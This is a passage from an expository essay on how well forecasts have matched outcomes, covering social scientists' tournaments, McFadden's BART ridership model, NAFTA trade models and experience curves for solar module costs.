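The simulation shows that luck can keep the best possible accuracy low even for a forecaster who knows the starting conditions perfectly. It does not establish the limit for the real Twitter, because changing one assumption moved the simulated limit from 0.93 to 0.60, and real users are more complicated than simulated ones. The models achieved 0.48 with these data, but the true limit could be well above that.

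### Social scientists against simple baselines

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested forecasts of national averages rather than of individual songs, children or tweets. In May 2020, the psychologist Igor Grossmann and a large group of colleagues gave 86 teams of scientists about three years of monthly American data and asked them to forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams made forecasts with six more months of data.

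The 12 series included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each of the two main parties, and several measures of racial and gender bias. The organisers used three baselines: the historical average, a random walk that starts from recent values, and a straight trend line.

| | May 2020 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Series on which scientists clearly beat all three baselines | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
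| Series on which they clearly beat the average of the baselines | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Beating all three baselines is hard because a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which one will do best. Even so, the scientists did poorly for people who study these subjects. In November, their error for political polarisation was about twice that of the straight trend line. In the May tournament, the organisers also gave the data to 802 members of the public, and the scientists were clearly more accurate than the public on only four of the 12 series.

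The tournaments measured how well social scientists forecast, not how predictable the series were. A better method might have produced much more accurate forecasts. All 12 series also came from one country, and the forecasts all covered the first year of the pandemic, when older data were a poor guide.

Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, included people from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. But only one of the top teams from May was also among the winners in November, so luck probably played a large part in who won.

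*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change from 2018 to 2020 and beyond* had somewhat more success. Its forecasts, recorded in advance, relied on a theory that opinions move towards positions with better arguments about harm and fairness. For 60 questions in a 2021 national survey, the forecasts typically missed by about 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the benchmark that the researchers had chosen beforehand (average squared errors of 29.7 and 32.7). However, continuing each opinion's past trend, without using the theory, gave the same average squared error as the forecasts.

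## Forecasts of particular changes: a railway, a trade agreement and technology costs

Forecasters in the tournaments predicted how the attitudes of a whole society would change. Forecasters can also predict narrower things, such as how many commuters will use a new railway, how a trade agreement will affect each industry, or what solar panels will cost in ten years. The results have been very mixed, but it is easier to work out why these forecasts succeeded or failed because fewer causes are involved.

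### Who would take the new train

In 1971 the San Francisco area was building an electric rail system called BART. Planners then mostly used gravity models to forecast travel. These models divide a city into zones. In these models, the number of trips between two zones rises with their people and jobs and falls with travel time, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. They can estimate the effect of widening a motorway, but are little help with a kind of transport that nobody in the city has used yet.

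The economist Daniel McFadden modelled individual travellers instead of zones. He recalls in Access Magazine that his team's motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel." He later won a Nobel prize for this line of work.

In McFadden's approach, each commuter picks the option with the highest utility, a score for how attractive it is to that person. Part of the score, *V*, depends on things a researcher can measure, such as time and cost. The rest varies from person to person for reasons the researcher can't see. If these hidden parts are independent and follow a certain bell-like distribution, the probability that a commuter chooses option *i* is

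*P*ᵢ = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ),

where the sum covers all the available options. This is the logit formula.

Suppose *V* = −0.05 × minutes − 0.5 × dollars, so that commuters dislike paying one dollar as much as losing ten minutes. The table shows what happens when a train becomes available alongside the car and the bus.

| | Minutes | Dollars | *V* | Share before the train | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
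| Car | 30 | 3 | −3.0 | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| Bus | 70 | 1 | −4.0 | 26.9% | 18.6% |
| Train | 50 | 2 | −3.5 | | 30.7% |

A researcher can estimate the numbers −0.05 and −0.5 from choices that people already make between cars and buses. To forecast the train's share, the researcher then needs only its expected travel time and fare. The method also partly answers the Lucas critique, because people's willingness to pay for a faster journey need not change when a railway opens.

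McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972, surveyed a larger group in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

| | BART's share of work trips |
|---|---|
| Official forecast, 1973 | 15% |
| McFadden's forecast | 6.3% |
| Actual share, 1975 | 6.2% |

A miss of 0.1 percentage points is smaller than we should expect even from a perfect model, because a survey of 1,000 commuters has a margin of error of about 1.5 points if the true share is 6.2%. McFadden also admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, which raised the forecast for BART, and how many people would still take the bus, which lowered it.

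The logit formula makes the mistake about buses more likely. In the example, there are about 2.7 car drivers for each bus passenger both before and after the train arrives, because the formula makes a new option take the same fraction of customers from every existing one. A real train probably attracts bus passengers more easily than drivers. McFadden and others later developed versions of the model that group similar options.

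Even so, McFadden's forecast was far better than the official one, which was more than twice the actual share. He says the official figure was based loosely on gravity models and partly on enthusiasm for the project. BART also overestimated its total ridership. According to a note in Access Magazine (2016), it expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400. About thirty years after opening, BART was carrying some 313,000 one-way trips per weekday, but that doesn't make the 1975 forecast right, because by then the district had 34% more people, the network had new lines, and the roads were more crowded.

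According to the same note, few later forecasts for railways in other American cities came close to the actual numbers, although McFadden's models were freely available. A good model therefore doesn't ensure a good forecast if the people using it want a high number, since they can assume a faster train or a lower fare.

McFadden also had an easier problem than most of the forecasters in earlier sections. He was looking only a few years ahead, and most commuters choose largely on their own. The main feedback is balancing, since drivers who switch to the train leave more room on the road for others. He couldn't know every commuter's circumstances, which was Hayek's objection, but he could survey a sample of them.

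### Forecasting a trade agreement

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994 and gradually removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Several teams had forecast its effects with applied general equilibrium models. Like Pareto's equations, these models find a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market.

In *Quantitative Trade Models*, Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016) describe a typical model. One household represents all the consumers in a country. Firms in each industry combine labour, capital and supplies from other industries. The modeller calibrates the model to one year's data, sets the tariffs to zero, and solves for the new equilibrium.

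The models also need a reason why a country both imports and exports cars, for example. Most assume that buyers treat goods from different countries as different products, even within one industry. If Canadians choose between Mexican and Japanese shoes, a common version of the assumption is

*q*ₘ/*q*ⱼ = *k*(*p*ⱼ/*p*ₘ)^*σ*.

Here *q*ₘ and *q*ⱼ are the quantities of Mexican and Japanese shoes that Canadians buy, and *p*ₘ and *p*ⱼ are their prices including tariffs. The elasticity *σ* measures how readily buyers switch when prices change. The modeller chooses *k* so that the formula matches existing trade.

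Suppose *σ* is 3 and Canada removes a 10% tariff on Mexican shoes. If nothing else changes, sales of Mexican shoes rise by about a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33) relative to Japanese ones, whether they started at 1,000 dollars or 100 million. If Mexico sold no shoes in Canada before, *k* is zero and the model predicts that it will still sell none. The model can only multiply existing trade, so it treats a product that high tariffs kept out as one that Canadians don't want.

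The original forecasts were mainly about how much better off each country would be. In *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, Kehoe and Kehoe summarised four teams' results as a gain of 2 to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and none for Canada. Nobody can observe such gains directly, but trade is easier to check because customs offices record it.

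Kehoe checked three of the most prominent models in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003, published as a book chapter in 2005). He found that they "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade and largely failed to predict which industries would be affected most. He repeated the check with later data in *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (2014). The table shows his results for some industries in one model, by the economist Horacio Sobarzo. The figures are the percentage growth in American and Canadian exports to Mexico between 1989 and 2009, relative to the size of Mexico's economy.

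| Industry | Sobarzo's model | Actual growth | Forecast from barely traded products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | −2.7 | 218.5 | 115.9 |
| Beverages | −1.8 | 189.0 | 143.2 |
| Textiles | −1.2 | 131.3 | 175.7 |
| Food | −5.0 | 128.8 | 94.7 |
| Non-electrical machinery | 20.7 | 115.8 | 76.9 |
| Transport equipment | 11.2 | 97.7 | 56.7 |
| Iron and steel | 17.7 | 92.0 | 115.7 |
| Wood | 11.7 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
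| Petroleum | −6.8 | −71.2 | 68.1 |

The model did not predict trade growth of more than 21% in any of the 21 industries, but trade grew by more than that in 19 of them. It predicted a decline in nine industries, but trade declined only in petroleum.

Some of the gap in size arises because Sobarzo forecast only the effect of removing trade barriers, while the actual figures also include the effects of everything else that happened over 20 years. But the model should still have shown which industries would grow most. The correlation between predicted and actual growth was −0.12 when Kehoe gave larger industries more weight, so a random ranking would have done about as well.

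### Goods that had barely been traded

Kehoe and the economist Kim Ruhl found that much of the growth in trade after a trade agreement comes from products that the countries had hardly traded before. Cars, for example, made up less than 1% of Mexico's exports to Canada before NAFTA but a far larger share by 1999, according to a passage from *The Economist* quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can macromodels and simulations be trusted?* (2006).

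Tariffs had made some of these products unprofitable to export. To export others, firms first had to pay to find customers and set up distribution in the other country, which became worthwhile when tariffs fell. A model based on existing trade includes neither possibility. It has the problem Allen described, because the modeller fixes the list of traded products before the policy changes it.

Kehoe and his co-workers turned this finding into a simple forecasting rule. They rank all products by how much two countries already trade them and mark the least traded ones that together make up 10% of trade. In American exports to Mexico, these products account for nearly three quarters of all product categories. The rule predicts that trade will grow fastest in industries where the least traded products make up a large share.

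For example, the least traded products made up 73% of Canada's exports of metal goods to Mexico in 1989, but only 14% of America's. The rule predicted that Canada's exports would grow by 238% and America's by 90%. Canada's actually grew by 2,699%, from a tiny base, and America's by 86%. Across all the industries in Sobarzo's model, the rule's forecasts had a correlation of 0.47 with actual growth, but were far off for wood and petroleum.

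NAFTA is not a fair test of the rule, because Kehoe knew how the older models had failed when he helped design it. Kehoe and colleagues tried the rule on four later agreements, involving the United States, Australia, Chile, China and New Zealand, and compared it with GTAP, a general equilibrium model widely used by governments. Across the eight directions of trade, GTAP's forecasts had an average correlation of zero with actual growth, compared with 0.49 for the rule, which did better in all eight. Actual growth was again known before anyone calculated the forecasts, but the rule has only one input, so there was little to adjust. Kehoe acknowledges that the rule's weakness is its lack of theory. It can't be used to predict what would happen if tariffs fell by half instead of to zero, unless someone adds an estimate of how trade responds to tariffs.

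General equilibrium models may predict better than these tests suggest. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, tested newer models using mostly pre-NAFTA data. One of them, in which producers within an industry differ in efficiency, predicted that trade among the three countries would grow by 25.9% as a share of their total trade, and the actual figure was 26.1%. The correlation between its predicted changes in industries' import shares and the actual changes was between 0.72 and 0.98 for four of the six directions of trade. The other two were between Canada and Mexico, which had traded very little before, and every model made large errors there.

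By contrast, Kehoe and colleagues found an average correlation of about zero for another new model of the same family, ranging from −0.68 for Mexico's exports to Canada to 0.54 for America's exports to Mexico. One likely reason is that Kehoe and colleagues measured growth in exports, while Fox and colleagues measured each country's share of imports. If Americans buy many more computers from every country, Mexico's computer exports grow but its share may not. The share better measures the effect of a trade agreement, but a Mexican factory owner would care more about exports.

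The good results also depend on information that forecasters didn't have in 1993. Fox and colleagues included quotas and other barriers besides tariffs, but the earliest suitable figures they could find were from 1999 to 2001. Their most accurate model also used an elasticity of 8, from research published in 2002. Mexico's average tariff on manufactured goods was 13.7%, or 31.4% with the other barriers included. In the shoe formula, removing a 13.7% barrier with an elasticity of 3 raises relative sales by 47%, while removing a 31.4% barrier with an elasticity of 8 raises them almost ninefold.

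Adding realistic detail did not reliably help either. When Kehoe and colleagues tested a version of the newer model without the links between industries, its forecasts were about as good as the full version's. Adding agents to the simulation of Austria had made similarly little difference.

Such models can work well for other policies. In 1986 Spain joined the European Community and replaced many sales taxes with a value-added tax. Kehoe reports that the forecasts of a model he had helped build had a correlation of 0.99 with the changes in five parts of the government's finances. For changes in consumer prices, the correlation was −0.08 when the model included only the new policies, but 0.94 when it also included that year's outside shocks, such as the collapse in oil prices. The tax change was easier to forecast than NAFTA because Spaniards went on buying mostly the same things, taxed differently,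 whereas NAFTA changed which things people bought from abroad.

### Costs that fall with experience

Barely traded goods were hard to forecast because they were new to the market. The price of solar panels, by contrast, has followed a fairly regular path since the 1950s, even though one would expect inventions to be harder still to forecast. The argument from novelty implies that nobody can list the next decade's improvements to a solar panel.

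In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. This pattern, now called Wright's law, is

*C* = *aZ*^*ω*,

where *C* is the cost of one unit, *Z* is cumulative output, *a* is a constant and *ω* is a negative number. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^*ω*. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate that *ω* is −0.38 for solar modules, the panels that turn light into electricity. Since 2^−0.38 is about 0.77, each doubling makes modules about 23% cheaper. If a module costs 100 dollars, it will cost 77 dollars after one doubling, 59 after two and 45 after three.

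In a simpler model, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of output. Researchers call this Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. The table gives both rates for several products, calculated from the estimates of Lafond and colleagues.

| Product | Fall in cost per year | Growth in cumulative output per year | Fall in cost per doubling |
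|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 89% | 38% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Milk | 2% | 0.7% | 83% |

The figure for milk, which measures performance instead of cost, is a reason to interpret Wright's law cautiously. Growing at 0.7% a year, cumulative output takes about a century to double. Dairy farming improved by 2% a year during that time, but experience of producing milk is unlikely to have been the only reason.

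Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast if cumulative output grows at a steady rate. Cumulative output of solar modules doubles about every 2.2 years, so a 23% fall in cost with each doubling is the same as an 11% fall every year. Cumulative output usually grows steadily because one bad year hardly affects a running total. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that Wright's law forecast best among several proposed laws, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond and colleagues also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, although their forecasts with it used actual future output, while those with Moore's law used only past costs.

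The choice between the laws matters to a government considering a subsidy. If Wright's law describes a real cause, a subsidy that brings about an extra doubling of output makes solar modules 23% cheaper. If costs depend only on time, the subsidy has no effect on them. Past data can't easily show which is right, because output rose over time. Falling costs may also cause output to rise, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The forecasting record is therefore good evidence that costs will keep falling if things continue as before, but it tells us little about what a new policy would do.

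### Testing the forecasts on 53 technologies

A trend that looks smooth on a chart can still be useless for forecasting, so *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested forecasts against historical costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, Farmer and Lafond calculated the average yearly change in cost over six years and assumed that it would continue. They compared this forecast with actual costs up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward one year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in total.

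They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the effects of shocks last. A factory fire that raises costs this year therefore raises the starting point for every later year. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used. The term *τ* comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from not knowing the true trend. For a forecast ten years ahead, it is 20 if the forecaster has only five past changes but 3 if there are 33. More history therefore helps, but even unlimited history would not remove the *τ*.

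The actual errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explain this by adding an assumption that good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones, so the shocks cancel out less. They chose the strength of this effect to match the errors, so the size of their error ranges isn't a fully independent result. Estimating the effect directly from the cost data gave a weaker effect and ranges that were too narrow.

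The set of technologies also makes the trends look more reliable than they were. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. Someone making forecasts in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the oil crisis of 1973 raised the cost of making plastics. But the test still includes thousands of failures and near misses, which a chart of a single successful technology would not.

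Farmer and Lafond then forecast solar module prices from 2013, when they were 82 cents per watt of capacity. The table gives the central forecasts and 95% ranges from their full formula, in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13 to $1.30 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.27 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

In 2025 Chinese manufacturers were selling standard modules for export at roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 money. That price is within the range but far below the central forecast. The comparison makes solar power look slightly cheaper than it should, because the original data are average prices from several markets and many Chinese manufacturers were selling at a loss. Because of tariffs, American buyers paid two to three times as much.

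The highest price in the range is 26 times the lowest, so the actual price could easily fall within it. Still, the forecast correctly gave a large fall as the most likely result and put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Investors can use such odds if the ranges prove reliable across many technologies.

### Energy models and experts

People who modelled the whole energy system did much worse on solar power. In 2022 Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Farmer collected 2,905 projections of how fast its cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall, and the actual rate to an 80% fall. Continuing the old trend of about 10% a year would have given a forecast of 65%, which is still too small but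 much closer.

The energy models contained far more detail than the trend, but detail about power stations and grids can't correct a bad assumption about the price of panels. Some modellers had even set a minimum for solar costs, and actual costs later fell below it.

Experts have not done much better than the models. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. In 2021 Jing Meng, Way and colleagues compared experts' forecasts for several energy technologies with forecasts based on past trends. Both kinds of forecast underestimated progress in most cases, but those based on trends were closer. Experts were too optimistic about nuclear power and too pessimistic about solar, so simply making their forecasts more optimistic would not correct them.

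Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that modellers should stop presenting their results as forecasts. They note that projections around 2000 largely omitted solar power, which is now central to planning. They also note that biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture have featured prominently in projections, although their actual use depends on factors the models often leave out.

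Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose a projection depends on 15 independent quantities, each with a normal distribution. The chance that all of them fall within two standard deviations of their expected values is 0.954¹⁵, or about one half. Large models have hundreds of uncertain inputs, so at least one will almost certainly take an extreme value. The central scenario describes a future in which nothing surprising happens, which is very unlikely.

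They recommend using a model to find out how something works. For example, a modeller should explain that a policy lowers investors' risk, which lowers interest rates and makes wind farms cheaper to finance, rather than announce that it would increase wind power by 20 to 50%. Other people can then test the explanation without trusting the model. This is close to what Hayek called "explanation of the principle". It is good advice for long-range scenarios with hundreds of inputs.

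But Elder and colleagues go too far when they call predictive results inherently unreliable. They argue that nobody can check a projection against a future that has not happened yet, but anyone can check old projections against what happened, as Way and his co-authors did. They also say the rise of solar power was not foreseeable. Its full extent probably wasn't, but a modeller in 2010 could have used the trend from three decades of falling prices instead of 2.6%. A government choosing between power stations needs some estimate of future costs, and refusing to forecast usually means assuming that today's costs will continue.

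### Where steady progress stops

Costs can fall steadily when progress consists of many small steps. Imagine 100 possible improvements to a solar panel, each with a 50% chance of success over the next decade and each cutting the cost by 2%. About 50 will succeed, which leaves the cost at 36% of its starting value. Nobody can say which improvements will work, but the number of successes will usually be between 45 and 55, which puts the cost between 33% and 40%. If progress instead depends on a single invention with a 50% chance of success, the cost ends up at either 36% or 100%.

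Real technologies are less regular than the example with 100 improvements, because one event can affect many steps at once. Solar module prices stopped falling for several years in the 2000s, during a shortage of purified silicon. The trend then resumed with an unusually steep fall.

Mined fuels have not become steadily cheaper. Coal's price, adjusted for inflation, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years without any lasting trend, and oil and gas also cost about what they did in 1890. Miners get better at digging, but they also use up the easiest deposits, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Nordhaus was right that World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, lacked the steady improvement found in many manufactured goods, but one can't assume the same rate of improvement for every mined resource.

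Fuel also limits how cheap a power station's electricity can become. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, so even if every other cost disappeared, the electricity would be only 60% cheaper. At their usual rate of decline, solar modules become that much cheaper in about nine years.

Nuclear electricity became two to three times as expensive over several decades, and fuel prices can't explain much of the rise because uranium is a small part of the cost. A plausible explanation is that builders have few chances to repeat a step and improve it. Reactors are large, each takes years to build, and builders often change the design or have to meet new safety rules, whereas a solar factory makes millions of nearly identical panels. But this explanation came after the costs had risen, and in the 1950s many engineers expected nuclear power to follow the usual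 pattern of falling costs.

A reliable forecast of one part's price can also become less useful as that part gets cheaper. If panels make up half the cost of a solar power station, an 80% fall in their price makes the station 40% cheaper. Panels are then only a sixth of the remaining cost, so another 80% fall would make the station just 13% cheaper. The other costs, such as land, wiring, labour and loans, have fallen more slowly, and storage adds to the cost of a grid that relies heavily on solar power.
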